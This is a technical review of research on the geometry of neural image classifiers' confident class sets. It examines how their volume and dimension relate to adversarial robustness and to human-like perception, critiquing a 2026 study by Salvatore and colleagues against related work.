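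A set can have nearly as many dimensions as the space containing it and still have zero volume. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) prove that the inputs to which a smooth function assigns a given value form a set of D − 1 dimensions, where D is the dimension of the input space, provided the function's gradient is not zero there. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so under this condition the images to which a smooth classifier assigns a cat probability of exactly 95% would form a 3,071-dimensional set with zero volume.

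Salvatore and colleagues refer to an estimated volume once, when they illustrate their argument with an ellipsoid whose axes have random lengths between 6 and 30. They say it has roughly the volume of the ordinary network's set. If these lengths are measured from the centre, as in their derivation, the ellipsoid has about 10^275 times the volume of the entire cube, so its volume cannot match that of a set inside the cube. This is probably because an ellipsoid approximates the set poorly. Even an ellipsoid with the same variance as the cube would have axes of about 16 and a volume about 10^234 times the cube's.

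### Ten classes in one cube

The confident sets of different classes cannot overlap, so on average each of the ten CIFAR-10 sets can fill at most a tenth of the cube, and each of the 1,000 ImageNet sets at most a thousandth. At most one class can fill nearly all of the cube, yet all ten CIFAR-10 classes have a PR of about 3,060.

This objection only limits the claim. A tenth of the cube would still be exponentially larger than people's "cat" set if that set fills as little of the cube as the earlier calculations suggest. But we cannot determine from the PR whether a class fills a tenth of the cube or one part in 10^100.

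CLIP's sets can overlap, so the objection does not apply to them, but the team's noise scores contradict the claim that these sets fill the cube. White noise is practically a random sample of all possible images, and it scores about 0.25 against ordinary descriptions, far below the 0.6 needed to belong to the set. Unless scores vary enormously between noise images, nearly the whole cube is outside the set for each of these descriptions. A set can evidently have a PR above 135,000 and a volume close to zero.

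### Direct measurements of volume

The simplest way to measure a set's volume is to draw random images from the cube and count how many belong to it. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, point out that the accuracy of this method does not depend on the number of dimensions. If a set fills a share V of the cube, the standard error with n images is

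√(V(1 − V)/n)

which is at most 0.05 percentage points for a million images. Burfitt and colleagues used the method to measure the zones around the borders between classes, not the classes themselves.

Salvatore and colleagues' search could provide estimates of the class volumes with almost no extra computation. It checks each random starting image before changing it, so the share that already pass the threshold estimates the class's volume. If none of a million images passed, though, we would know only that the volume was probably below about three parts in a million, and it could still be anything from one part in ten million to one in 10^1000 or less.

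*Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) adapts a method from physics to count much rarer images. The program repeatedly changes an image's pixels and tallies the network's outputs. It uses the network's gradient to favour changes that lead to outputs that have been rare so far. Correcting for this bias gives the relative number of images that produce each output. On images of 25 black or white pixels, the results almost exactly matched a check of all 33.5 million possible images.

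The team then applied the method to a small network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones with 97.8% accuracy. The network gives each 784-pixel picture a single score, whose sign determines the digit. Real digits scored between −20 and 12. Nearly all possible pictures scored around −55, so the network was almost completely certain that they showed the same digit. Pictures with a score of −20 were rarer by a factor of about e^2000, or 10^869, and those with positive scores were rarer still.

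These numbers are rough. The paper gives a factor of e^5500 for pictures with a score of 18, but 256 levels per pixel allow only 256^784 possible pictures, or about e^4347. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't proved their method converges. The overall pattern is easier to trust, because 60 million steps of random pixel changes without the gradient raised the score only from −55 to −53, as one would expect if almost every picture scores near −55.

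In this network, one digit's confident set fills nearly all of the input space, while the other's fills a tiny fraction of it. The volumes of two classes in the same network can therefore differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude. This network is far simpler than those in the 2026 study. The calculation for a larger network, ResNet-18, had not converged, so the team drew no conclusion about its volumes.

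The team also checked groups of 200 pictures with the most extreme scores and found no recognisable digits. Finding none in 200 suggests that fewer than about 1.5% of such pictures are recognisable. But a sample of 200 is too small to tell whether the fraction is one in a hundred or one in 10^100, and the exponential claim is about differences of that kind.

A follow-up, *Evaluation of human-model prediction difference on the Internet Scale of Data* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), shows how to combine such counts with human judgement. The method sorts inputs into groups by the network's output z and estimates the number of inputs in each group, ρ(z). People then rate a few inputs from each group, which gives an average agreement r(z) between 0 and 1. The share of accepted inputs with which people agree is

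Σ r(z) ρ(z) / Σ ρ(z)

where the sums run over all accepted groups. This is close to the quantity one would want for "cat", but the team tested it on language models, with 30 ratings per group. For image classifiers, the same difficulty would arise as with the digits: if people reject all 30 pictures in the largest group, the true share could still be a few percent or practically zero.

### The shape of confident sets

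Balasubramanian and colleagues studied how far a confident region extends from a photograph. In one example, they started from a goose and moved towards a photograph of a Scottish terrier without letting the network's confidence in "goose" drop. At each step they

1. took the direction from the current image to the terrier,
2. removed the part of it that would change the goose probability,
3. moved a short way along what remained, and
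4. added a tiny change that raised the goose probability again.

The final image looked like the terrier, but an ordinary ResNet-50 still classified it as a goose with high confidence. The team repeated this for about 1,000 ImageNet photographs with five targets each. On average, the final images differed from their targets by 0.008 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a distance of about 3, whereas two random images of that size are 158 apart.

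The straight line between the starting photograph and the final image also stayed inside the region. The network's average confidence along these lines was 96%, close to the 99% for the starting photographs. The region around a goose photograph therefore has long arms that reach almost to photographs of other things, and the team suggests that it may have as many arms as there are images in all the other classes.

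High confidence is much less common between the arms than along them. The team tested 66 evenly spaced images in each of a set of triangles, with the starting photograph at one corner and two final images at the others. On average, only 51% of the images had a confidence within 0.1 of the photograph's. Relaxing this to 0.3 raised the share only to 54%, so most of the remaining images were well outside the region. If the 66 images include those on the edges, as the number suggests, about 20 of the images within 0.1 lie on the two arms, and only about three in ten of the images elsewhere in the triangle were that close. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the overall share was 79%.

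A set with this shape can have a high dimension and very little volume. For example, suppose 3,072 thin bars cross at the centre of the CIFAR-10 cube, one along each axis, each a tenth of a unit wide in every other direction. By symmetry, points spread evenly over the bars have a PR of 3,072, but together the bars fill less than one part in 10^3067 of the cube. Real confident regions are surely less extreme. The tests covered only two arms at a time, so they didn't measure how much of the space between thousands of arms belongs to the confident region.

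Not all members of a class are connected in this way. The team also made ordinary adversarial examples, slightly altered photographs that the network assigns to a chosen class, and drew straight lines from them to real photographs of that class. The network's confidence was high at both ends, but its median confidence dropped almost to zero in between. A curved path might still connect them. Salvatore and colleagues cite 2018 work by Fawzi and colleagues that describes the regions assigned to a class as connected but not convex.

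### Close to everything, and still small

A class can have very little volume and still be close to almost every image. For example, a network might label an image "cat" when a weighted sum of its pixels, with weights of equal size, exceeds a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 1.7 units from the average random image, which is about as far as an 8/255 attack can move a picture. Random images vary in the direction of the weights with a standard deviation of only 0.29 units, so the cut-off is almost six standard deviations away. The "cat" set then fills about two billionths of the cube, but nearly every random image is within about two units of it.

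A set with large volume must have members close to most possible images, although this closeness is no evidence of large volume. By a standard theorem about high-dimensional cubes, any set that fills a tenth of the CIFAR-10 cube has a member within 1.7 units of more than 99.8% of all possible images.

The 2026 search measures how close the class comes to a typical image in the cube. It can do this because its starting images are a fair sample of the cube, although its final images are not a fair sample of the class. The squared distance is close to zero for the ordinary networks and reaches about 600 for the most robust ones. The earlier results from photographs, including the random slices by Fort and colleagues, are consistent with this.

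This supports a version of the exponential claim without measuring volume. A cautious assumption is that the search moves almost every random image by at most 5 units. A ball with that radius fills only about one part in 10^1318 of the CIFAR-10 cube. If the starting images that lead to any one end point fill at most one such ball, the search must have at least about 10^1318 different end points. The network confidently assigns all of them to the class, and the ones the team displays for ordinary networks look like static.

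An ordinary network classifies exponentially many images as "cat" that people would not, and one of them lies near almost any starting point. But people also recognise cats in an enormous number of images, so this does not show that the network accepts more images than people do. For example, a recognisable 16 by 16 cat in a 32 by 32 frame of static leaves 2,304 colour values free to vary, which allows about 10^5548 different image files.

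## Dimension and vulnerability to adversarial examples

A small change to almost any image of random noise can make an ordinary network confidently assign it to any given class, and an attacker can usually find a small change that makes the network confidently misclassify a photograph too. Salvatore and colleagues attribute this to the dimension of the class sets. They argue that the more dimensions a class set has, the more of the input space it fills and the closer it comes to every image outside it. If the "cat" set passes close to every photograph of a dog, a tiny change to any of those photographs is enough to make the network classify it as a cat.

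If the hypothesis is right, networks with higher-dimensional class sets should have lower robust accuracy, and their class sets should lie closer to a random image. Salvatore and colleagues also draw the stronger conclusion that no network can become robust unless its class sets have about as few dimensions as human concepts.

### The distance to an ellipsoid

Dimension alone does not determine how far a set is from an image, so Salvatore and colleagues calculate the distance for a simple shape. They replace the class set with a filled ellipsoid that has d axes in the D-dimensional input space, like a flat disc (d = 2) in a room (D = 3). The ellipsoid's centre and the image are two random points in the cube.

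The difference between two random pixel values has a variance of 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6, so the line from the centre to the image has an expected squared length of D/6. This line has two perpendicular parts. The part along the ellipsoid's d axes has an expected squared length of d/6. The other part has an expected squared length of (D − d)/6 and lies in directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, so the image must move the full length of this part to reach the ellipsoid.

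Along the axes, the image has to move only if it lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge. In high dimensions, its distance from the centre in these directions is nearly always close to √(d/6). Salvatore and colleagues treat the ellipsoid as a ball whose radius R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The gap is then √(d/6) − R, or zero if the ball reaches that far. Adding the two squared distances gives

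expected squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

In the CIFAR-10 example, the radii are random lengths between 6 and 30, so R is about 19.3. With d = 20, the formula gives a squared distance of 509, almost as much as the 512 between two random images. With d = 3,072, it gives about 11.

Salvatore and colleagues give a value of about 50 at full dimension. The difference seems to come from treating the ellipsoid as a ball. When the radii are this unequal, the short ones bring the surface to only about 13.4 units from the centre in a typical direction. Finding the nearest point of the ellipsoid without this simplification gives a squared distance of about 52.

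An attack with the usual limit can cover a squared distance of at most 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3. Even the full-dimensional ellipsoid is out of reach, because its squared distance is about 4 times this maximum by the formula and 17 times by the fuller calculation. In the model, adding axes brings a set closer if nothing else changes, but the model does not reproduce the scale of real attacks.

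The model's distances also depend on the position and size of the class set. A class that spread through the whole cube would have its centre near the middle rather than at a random point. Moving the ellipsoid there lowers the squared distance from 509 to 254 at d = 20, and from 52 to about 3.5 at full dimension. A ball with all 3,072 dimensions, a radius of 15 and a random centre would still be at a squared distance of 58, much farther than an attacker could move an image. So even in this model, a class set can stay safely away from other images by being small, without having a low dimension.

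Strictly speaking, every real class set has the full 3,072 dimensions, which would make the formula's first term zero for every network. For a trained network, d therefore has to stand for the number of directions in which the set extends a long way, and the formula ignores the short ones.

### Tests on trained networks

Salvatore and colleagues tested their predictions on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 17 defended ones, all from RobustBench. As robust accuracy rises from zero to above 70%, the participation ratio (PR), averaged over the ten classes, falls from about 3,060 to about 250. The two-nearest-neighbour estimate (2NN) falls from at least 500 to about 150. None of these networks was trained to lower the dimension of its class sets.

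The decline is very uneven. A network that Wong, Rice and Kolter published in 2020 has a robust accuracy of 43.21%, yet the PR of its classes ranges from 1,397 for "dog" to 3,016 for "frog". The "frog" samples are nearly as spread out as those of a network with no robustness. In a 2023 network with a robust accuracy of 71.07%, the three lowest PR values are 140 for "horse", 133 for "dog" and 80 for "deer". A network can evidently be considerably robust while its measured dimension is still very high, although all the networks near the top of the ranking have much lower values.

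Salvatore and colleagues also compared 13 ImageNet networks on nine classes. They included only networks that label at least 70% of unaltered images correctly, so that the comparison would not simply separate good classifiers from bad ones. PR again fell as robust accuracy rose, and the networks with lower PR were further from random images.

On CIFAR-10, the squared distance from a random image to the point where the search enters the class set rises from nearly zero for the ordinary network to about 600 for the sets with the lowest dimension. These distances are upper bounds, because the search follows the gradient and may miss a nearer point, and the largest are probably too high. If the pixel values of a typical photograph differ from mid-grey by about 0.25, its squared distance from a random image is about 450. So if a robust network is more than 90% confident that even one such photograph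 shows a deer, almost every random image is within a squared distance of about 450 of its "deer" set.

In the searches from photographs towards "truck" described earlier, networks with larger distances from noise also had larger distances from photographs. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that noise is a reasonable substitute for photographs in these measurements. This supports using distances from noise to rank the networks, but not to measure how far an attacker must go, because attackers start from photographs.

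The accuracy of the network by Bartoldson and colleagues drops by 20 percentage points under attack, so about one image in five changes from right to wrong within a distance of 1.7 units. A squared distance of 600, by comparison, is about 24 units. An attack can succeed over a much shorter distance because it only has to make any wrong class the most probable, while the search has to make a chosen class more than 90% probable.

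An average distance can also hide what happens to the most vulnerable images. Robust accuracy depends on how many photographs have a wrong answer within the budget, so moving the class sets further from photographs that are already safe would raise the average distance without improving robust accuracy. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026), a theoretical paper, makes the related point that the distance to the nearest boundary does not determine how many more inputs become vulnerable as the budget grows.

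### Other possible causes of the correlation

The evidence so far is correlational. The trend appeared without anyone aiming for it, which makes the successful prediction more impressive but also means that nobody in this study changed the dimension to test its effect on robustness.

Adversarial training could produce the correlation by itself. It penalises a network whose scores change too much when a training image changes slightly. If this also makes the scores change more slowly across the rest of the cube, a search from noise has to go further to reach 90% confidence. Robust accuracy and distance would then rise together whether or not the dimension of the class sets was involved.

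#### The link between distance and dimension

The team's sampling method also makes the measured dimension depend on how far the images move. Images that barely move keep a PR close to that of their starting noise, whatever the shape of the class set. If the search moves each image by a squared distance of 1 along one shared direction, half of them forwards and half backwards, the PR is still about 2,935. With a squared distance of 10, it drops to about 575.

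A network whose class sets lie very close to noise will always appear high-dimensional in this procedure. The low PR values for the most robust networks are more informative, because a long search does not guarantee a low PR. Images moved far in unrelated directions would remain spread out, so the low values show that the search changes many different noise images in similar ways.

#### The confidence threshold

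A fixed threshold of 0.9 does not select comparable regions in different networks. An ordinary network's set includes typical photographs, but a robust network gives them a probability of only 60 to 70%, so its set excludes them.

The difference is clearer in the scores from which the network calculates its probabilities. If only one other class competes, a class has probability p when its score exceeds the other's by ln(p/(1 − p)). This lead is 0.62 for a photograph at 65% and 2.2 for a member of the set at the 90% threshold, so membership requires about 3.5 times the robust network's usual lead. An ordinary network at 95% has a lead of 2.9, and 3.5 times that would correspond to a threshold of about 99.997%.

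We could also make the ordinary network less confident by dividing all its scores by 4.8, which turns a probability of 95% into 65% when there is one competitor. No label would change, so the network would be as vulnerable as before. But its 0.9 set would shrink, the search would have to go further to reach it, and the PR of the samples might fall considerably. If it did, part of the measured trend would reflect differences in confidence.

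The size of this effect is unclear because Salvatore and colleagues use one threshold per dataset. That choice makes sense for studying what a network confidently perceives, but a threshold set relative to each network's confidence on photographs would be fairer for comparing networks.

### The opposite trend in 2022

The 2022 study by Fort and colleagues found that more robust networks have class sets of higher dimension. The two studies differ in almost every part of the comparison:

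| | Fort and colleagues, 2022 | Salvatore and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Wide residual networks of 11 widths | One ordinary network and 17 defended ones |
| Robustness to | Random noise and other image damage | Deliberate attacks |
| Dimension from | Random slices through photographs | Spread of altered noise images |
| Confidence threshold | 50% | 90% |
| Allowed pixel values | Unlimited | 0 to 1 |
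| More robust networks have | Higher dimension | Lower dimension |

The kind of robustness matters a great deal. If a photograph is near a flat border between two classes, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every pixel value typically moves it only 0.05 units towards or away from the border, because almost all of the movement is parallel to the border. The noise pushes the image across in about 2.3% of cases if the border is 0.1 units away, and in about 0.003% of cases if it is 0.2 units away.

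An attacker who can move the image up to 1.7 units straight towards the border can push it across in either case. Ordinary networks can therefore differ greatly in their resistance to noise while all having a robust accuracy of zero. The 2022 trend could hold among ordinary networks, and the 2026 trend could hold when we compare ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones.

This removes the contradiction but doesn't explain why resistance to noise should go with a higher dimension. The width of the networks may account for both. The estimators could also contribute, because stretching a set in a few directions lowers its PR but can leave the slice estimate high.

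The two studies are also hard to reconcile on how training data affects dimension. Fort and colleagues found that training on more images raised the effective dimension of every class. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that the synthetic images used in many of the best defences help by bringing a network's class sets closer to real photographs. Under their hypothesis, this should lower the dimension. Both could be right if extra images affect dimension differently in ordinary and adversarial training, but neither study tests this.

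The 2022 result does not refute the newer hypothesis as an explanation of deliberate attacks, but it rules out the general claim that lower-dimensional class sets make a network more robust to every type of damage, under every measure of dimension.

### Other explanations of adversarial examples

Researchers have proposed many explanations for adversarial examples since first describing them in 2014, but they haven't agreed on one. Salvatore and colleagues discuss the main proposals and argue that dimension explains things the others don't.

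#### Linearity

In 2015, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. A linear score multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If there are 3,072 weights, each +0.1 or −0.1, an attacker who shifts every pixel value by 8/255 in the most harmful direction changes the score by 9.6, because thousands of tiny contributions add up. Shifts of the same size in random directions typically change it by only 0.17.

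Salvatore and colleagues object that attacks that take many small steps, recalculating the gradient each time, work better than those that take one large step. If the network were linear near the photograph, the gradient would be the same everywhere nearby and recalculating it would not help. This is a good argument against linearity as a complete explanation. But a function can be curved enough that several steps work better than one and still be vulnerable mainly because thousands of small contributions add up.

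The two accounts also overlap, and both fit a two-class linear classifier equally well. Its flat border divides the cube into two full-dimensional sets, one for each class, and the border can easily be close enough to an input for an attacker to cross it.

#### Non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that networks rely on patterns that predict the label well but are too faint for people to notice. An attacker can fool the network by changing only these patterns. On this view, the network has learned real patterns in the photographs, but not the ones people use to recognise what the photographs show.

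Salvatore and colleagues reply that accepting such features is "a concession" that gives up on making machine vision resemble human vision. This is an objection to settling for such networks, and it leaves open whether the explanation is correct. They also argue that if these features were the only cause, we would not expect the entire class set to have fewer dimensions in robust networks.

The lower dimension after adversarial training could be a consequence of which features the network uses. If a network uses thousands of faint patterns, a search can raise the class probability by slightly changing any of them, and the images keep most of their original noise. If adversarial training makes the network insensitive to these patterns, the search has to build up the coarser ones that remain. This moves the images further, and in directions they share, which lowers the participation ratio (PR)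 of the samples.

#### Tilted boundaries and images unlike the training data

Tanay and Griffin argued in 2016 that the border between classes tilts, so that it passes close to the photographs along directions in which they vary little. Photographs vary little in fine detail, for instance, so training only weakly constrains how the network responds to it. The border can then lie very near a photograph without causing errors on ordinary test images, and an attacker can cross it by changing the fine detail.

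Salvatore and colleagues cite this work for its arguments against linearity and do not offer a separate objection to it. They complain more broadly that earlier researchers studying class borders had looked only near the photographs in a dataset, and not at the dimension of the class set as a whole. However, attacks also take place near photographs, so a tilted border could explain why they succeed even if the class set were small everywhere else.

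In 2019, Stutz, Hein and Schiele found adversarial examples that stay within the region of realistic images. Salvatore and colleagues cite this finding to argue that a related view cannot fully explain adversarial examples. On that view, networks work well on images like those they were trained on and fail as soon as an attacker leaves that region.

#### High-dimensional geometry

The closest competing explanation attributes adversarial examples to the high dimension of the input space or the data, rather than that of the network's class sets. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) developed this idea in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. They drew points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and trained a network to tell which sphere a point came from. It made no errors on 20 million random test points. But when they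 searched for errors by moving points only along the inner sphere, they found them at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

They also proved a limit for any classifier of these spheres. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

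Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

where n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of at most 0.10, and one error in ten million gives 0.23. The errors are furthest from the other points when they all lie in one round cap at a pole. But most of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so a cap that contains even 1% of it reaches almost that far.

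On this account, vulnerability follows from a small error rate, not from class sets with too many dimensions. One of the experiments shows that robustness does not always require low dimension. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network that always classifies an ellipsoid of points as the inner sphere. With unlimited training points, it learned an ellipsoid with radii between 1 and 1.3 along all 500 axes, which separates the spheres perfectly and leaves no adversarial examples on them. Points spread evenly through such an ellipsoid have a PR of at least 467.

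With only a million training points, the same kind of network made no errors on 20 million test points, but 325 of its 500 axes had a radius outside the correct range, so adversarial examples existed. Both networks' regions were full-dimensional ellipsoids, but they differed in how accurately they placed the border. Two spheres are much simpler than photographs, and robust image classifiers may need low-dimensional class sets even though the robust sphere classifier did not.

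Later proofs extended the argument from spheres to images in a cube, but they assume that the images of each class are spread widely. One result, by Shafahi and colleagues, applies to any class whose region fills less than half the cube. An attacker who can move an image by ε units can make the network misclassify it with probability at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

where U is the highest density that the class's images reach anywhere in the cube. If they were spread evenly, U would be 1. A budget of 1.7 units would then be enough for all but about eleven images in a million.

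In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) checked whether real image classes meet this assumption. They fitted a box around each class's images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average result corresponds to a box that fills about one part in 10^1067 of the cube. The density U must therefore be enormous, and the formula gives a negative probability, which is uninformative. The exact volume is unreliable because they had to add many flipped, rotated and cropped copies of each photograph to make the calculation possible. But the proof clearly does not apply to such a concentrated class.

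They then tested whether larger inputs make attacks easier in practice. They trained 192 networks on three image collections, at four resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, with and without defences. For the most robust network at each resolution, they measured the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it normally classified correctly. Between the lowest and highest resolutions, this change fell by a factor of about 6 for photographs of food and more than 20 for AI-generated pictures.

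The result depends partly on measuring the change per pixel value, because a 400 by 400 image has 39 times as many values as a 64 by 64 one. For food, the total distance an attacker had to cover rose from about 2.0 to 5.2 units. It would have risen to about 12 if the tolerated change per value had stayed the same, so the larger networks were more vulnerable than the increase in image size alone would imply.

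These experiments don't separate the dimension of the input space from that of the class sets. An ordinary network's class sets have a PR close to the number of pixel values, so raising the resolution should raise both. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the space, the distribution of real images or the design of neural networks.

Salvatore and colleagues' strongest argument against the geometric theories as a group is that the number of pixel values is fixed, while training can change a network's class sets. All 18 of their CIFAR-10 networks have the same 3,072 inputs, so the number of inputs can't explain why some are robust and others are not. The newer experiments support this point. At 64 by 64 pixels, adversarial training raised the squared change needed to fool ResNet-50 on food photographs by a factor of 23, a much larger effect than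 that of resolution. Robustness must therefore depend on something that training changes, although it need not be dimension.

The hypothesis also implies that every class is close to every image, so forcing the network to give one particular wrong answer should not be much harder than forcing any wrong answer. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested this. For the most robust network at each resolution, forcing a chosen class required a squared change 2.2 to 3.9 times as large on average as forcing any wrong answer, and up to 6.5 times as large for the hardest class. Even the hardest class was therefore at most about 2.5 times as far from the image as the nearest wrong answer.

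Some target classes were much easier to reach than others in the same network. If dimension determines how close a class set comes to other images, the easiest targets should be the classes with the highest dimension. Comparing classes within one network would avoid the differences in training that complicate the 18-network study, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did not estimate the dimension of the class sets.

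## Whether lower dimension means closer to human perception

Salvatore and colleagues link dimension to human perception as well as to robustness. In a few of the most robust networks, they found classes whose samples look like the right object, and these classes had the lowest dimension. They call such cases "sparks of alignment" and suggest that reducing the dimension of a network's perceptual manifolds towards that of human concepts can make its perception more like ours.

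### What the samples look like

Salvatore and colleagues show one sample per class from each of four CIFAR-10 networks. The samples come from the search they used to estimate dimension, which starts from static and stops when the network reaches 90% confidence.

| Robust accuracy | Recognisable samples | PR | 2NN, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | about 3,060 on average | 500 on average |
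| 43.21% | none | from 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | 295 (dog), 470 (frog) |
| 60.04% | dog, horse | 307, 289 | 176, 183 |
| 71.07% | horse, dog, deer | 140, 133, 80 | 89, 138, 89 |

Even at a robust accuracy of 43%, the samples look like noise in all ten classes. On ImageNet, samples from the lower-dimensional sets begin to show textures and parts of objects.

The team judged which samples were recognisable without testing this on other people. It knew the class of every image, and a deer is easier to make out in a blurry picture if one expects a deer. The five successes are also limited to dogs, horses and deer, which have similar shapes.

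These samples may be recognisable because the search changed them more, rather than because their classes have low dimension. The search starts from static and moves furthest for the classes with the lowest dimension, so it can produce something recognisable. It hardly moves for ordinary networks, so their samples will look like static whatever the shape of the class set.

### Eigenvalues, directions and spatial frequencies

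The team also compared the samples with CIFAR-10 photographs in three ways that use more information than a single dimension.

The first comparison uses the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. For photographs of trucks, these cover a very wide range, with a long tail below one millionth. The networks' eigenvalues spread out as robust accuracy rises, but even the most robust networks have no comparable tail.

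That tail is a poor standard for human perception. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every pixel value would raise every eigenvalue by 0.0025 and remove the tail, but people would still see trucks. The missing tail shows only that the samples differ from clean photographs, which doesn't mean they differ from what people recognise.

Salvatore and colleagues compare the principal directions themselves by taking the k directions that account for 90% of the variance in photographs and the k directions with the most variance in a network's samples. Each set spans a flat subspace. They find the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other, then repeat this using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen in the same subspace, until they have k angles. The alignment score is the average cosine of these angles. For example,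 the floor and a wall of a room share the line where they meet, so their first angle is 0 degrees. Their remaining directions are 90 degrees apart, so the score is the average of 1 and 0, which is 0.5.

Identical subspaces score 1, and unrelated ones score above 0. If k is 98, the number Fort and colleagues found for a CIFAR-10 class, two random subspaces of the 3,072-dimensional input space should score about 0.15. Ordinary networks scored no better than chance, and the most robust ones scored only slightly higher. Adding more of the network's directions raised the score only slightly faster than adding random directions would.

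The samples also differ in spatial frequency. Those from ordinary networks have a flat spectrum, like white noise. Those from more robust networks have relatively more power in coarse patterns, though less than photographs do.

Samples from all the networks have more total power than photographs. Salvatore and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of the cube and to the search, which tends to push pixel values towards the extremes. The starting noise accounts for some of the excess, because its variance is 0.083 per pixel value, compared with about 0.063 for photographs if their standard deviation is 0.25.

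The frequencies become more natural while the directions stay close to random, which is surprising because the main directions of photographs are themselves coarse patterns. This may be because the search adds much the same coarse pattern to every sample of a class. A shared pattern changes the frequency spectrum but not the covariance, which only measures how the samples differ from their average. If so, the alignment score would not measure the part of the "deer" samples that makes them look like deer.

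### What equal dimension would leave open

A network's "cat" samples could have exactly the same dimension as photographs of cats and still be entirely different images. For example, rearranging the 3,072 values of every cat photograph in the same random order preserves the distances between the images, the PR and the 2NN estimate, but makes every picture look like static. If a network accepted only these rearranged pictures as cats, its samples would match the photographs in dimension, but people would recognize practically none of them as cats.

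Comparing the directions and frequencies would reveal this trick, but those can match too. A program could draw random images from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the cat photographs. With enough images, their PR, eigenvalues, principal directions and frequency spectrum would all agree with those of the photographs. The images would look like smudges, because none of these measures captures how edges and shapes fit together into a cat.

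### Why robust networks' gradients look meaningful

A gradient has one number for each pixel value, so we can display it as a picture. For an ordinary network it usually looks like speckle, while for a robust one it often shows the outline and features of the object. Tsipras and colleagues reported this in 2019, and Santurkar and colleagues used it the same year to generate images with a robust classifier. It was therefore already known that following a robust network's gradient can produce recognisable pictures, and the 2026 study added the link to dimension.

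An explanation comes from Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* They assume that photographs lie on a surface of much lower dimension than the input space. If f is the probability of a class, a small change u to the image changes f by about ∇f·u. For random noise with variance σ² in every direction, the average squared change is σ²‖∇f‖². If we keep only the part of the noise that is at right angles to the surface, the average squared change is σ²‖∇f_off‖², where ∇f_off is the part of the gradient at right angles to the surface. The ratio of the two is

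‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²

This ratio measures the network's sensitivity to changes that leave the surface, relative to its overall sensitivity. It equals the share of the squared gradient that points off the surface. For example, if the gradient has length 3 along the surface and 1 at right angles to it, the ratio is 1/(3² + 1²), or one tenth. So for small changes, a network is insensitive to departures from the surface exactly when its gradient points along the surface, towards other realistic images.

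Robust training discourages sensitivity in every direction. But a network needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell a cat from a dog, whereas it can ignore other directions without losing accuracy on photographs. Srinivas and colleagues therefore expect robust training to remove mostly off-surface sensitivity, although they have not proved that it must.

They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by training networks with increasingly strong penalties on sensitivity. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, and compared each classifier's gradients with the score from a diffusion model. At first, off-surface sensitivity fell while sensitivity along the surface stayed about the same, and the gradients came to resemble the diffusion model's. Still stronger penalties also made the classifiers insensitive along the surface. Their accuracy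 fell steeply, and their gradients looked less natural again. However, another neural network measured the resemblance, and no people rated the pictures.

This account complicates the idea that robust networks have thinner class sets. If a classifier ignores changes that move an image off the surface, its region around a photograph must extend further in those thousands of directions. People ignore such changes too, so a human-like "cat" set would be thick around every cat photograph, though it would exclude most static. A low PR in samples that start from static therefore cannot mean that the set is thin near photographs.

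Recognisable samples and a low PR could also have the same cause. Moving many noise images in shared directions lowers their PR. If a robust network's gradient points in photograph-like directions even when the image is noise, the samples will also look more like photographs. However, Srinivas and colleagues' result concerns images on or very near the surface, and noise images are far from it.

### Images that only the network finds equivalent

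In the study of human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made the equivalent for neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They recorded the activations that a photograph produced at one stage of a network, then adjusted the pixels of a white-noise image until it produced nearly the same activations. In an ordinary classifier, each stage depends only on the previous one, so a good match at a late stage also gives the same final label.

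This resembles the sampling in the 2026 study but is stricter, because the image has to match a particular photograph's activations instead of just reaching a class probability. The judges here were about 20 participants per experiment who had no part in making the images. They sorted the images into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

People's recognition of these images fell to near chance at the latest stages of ten standard image networks, although the networks classified the images as easily as the original photographs. The same happened with networks trained without class labels and with speech-recognition networks.

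Adversarial training made the metamers significantly more recognisable, but training with random changes of the same size did not. Late-stage metamers were still much harder to recognise than photographs. Favouring smooth images during the search also helped people recognise an ordinary network's metamers, but less than adversarial training did, which suggests that the benefit of adversarial training did not come merely from smoother images.

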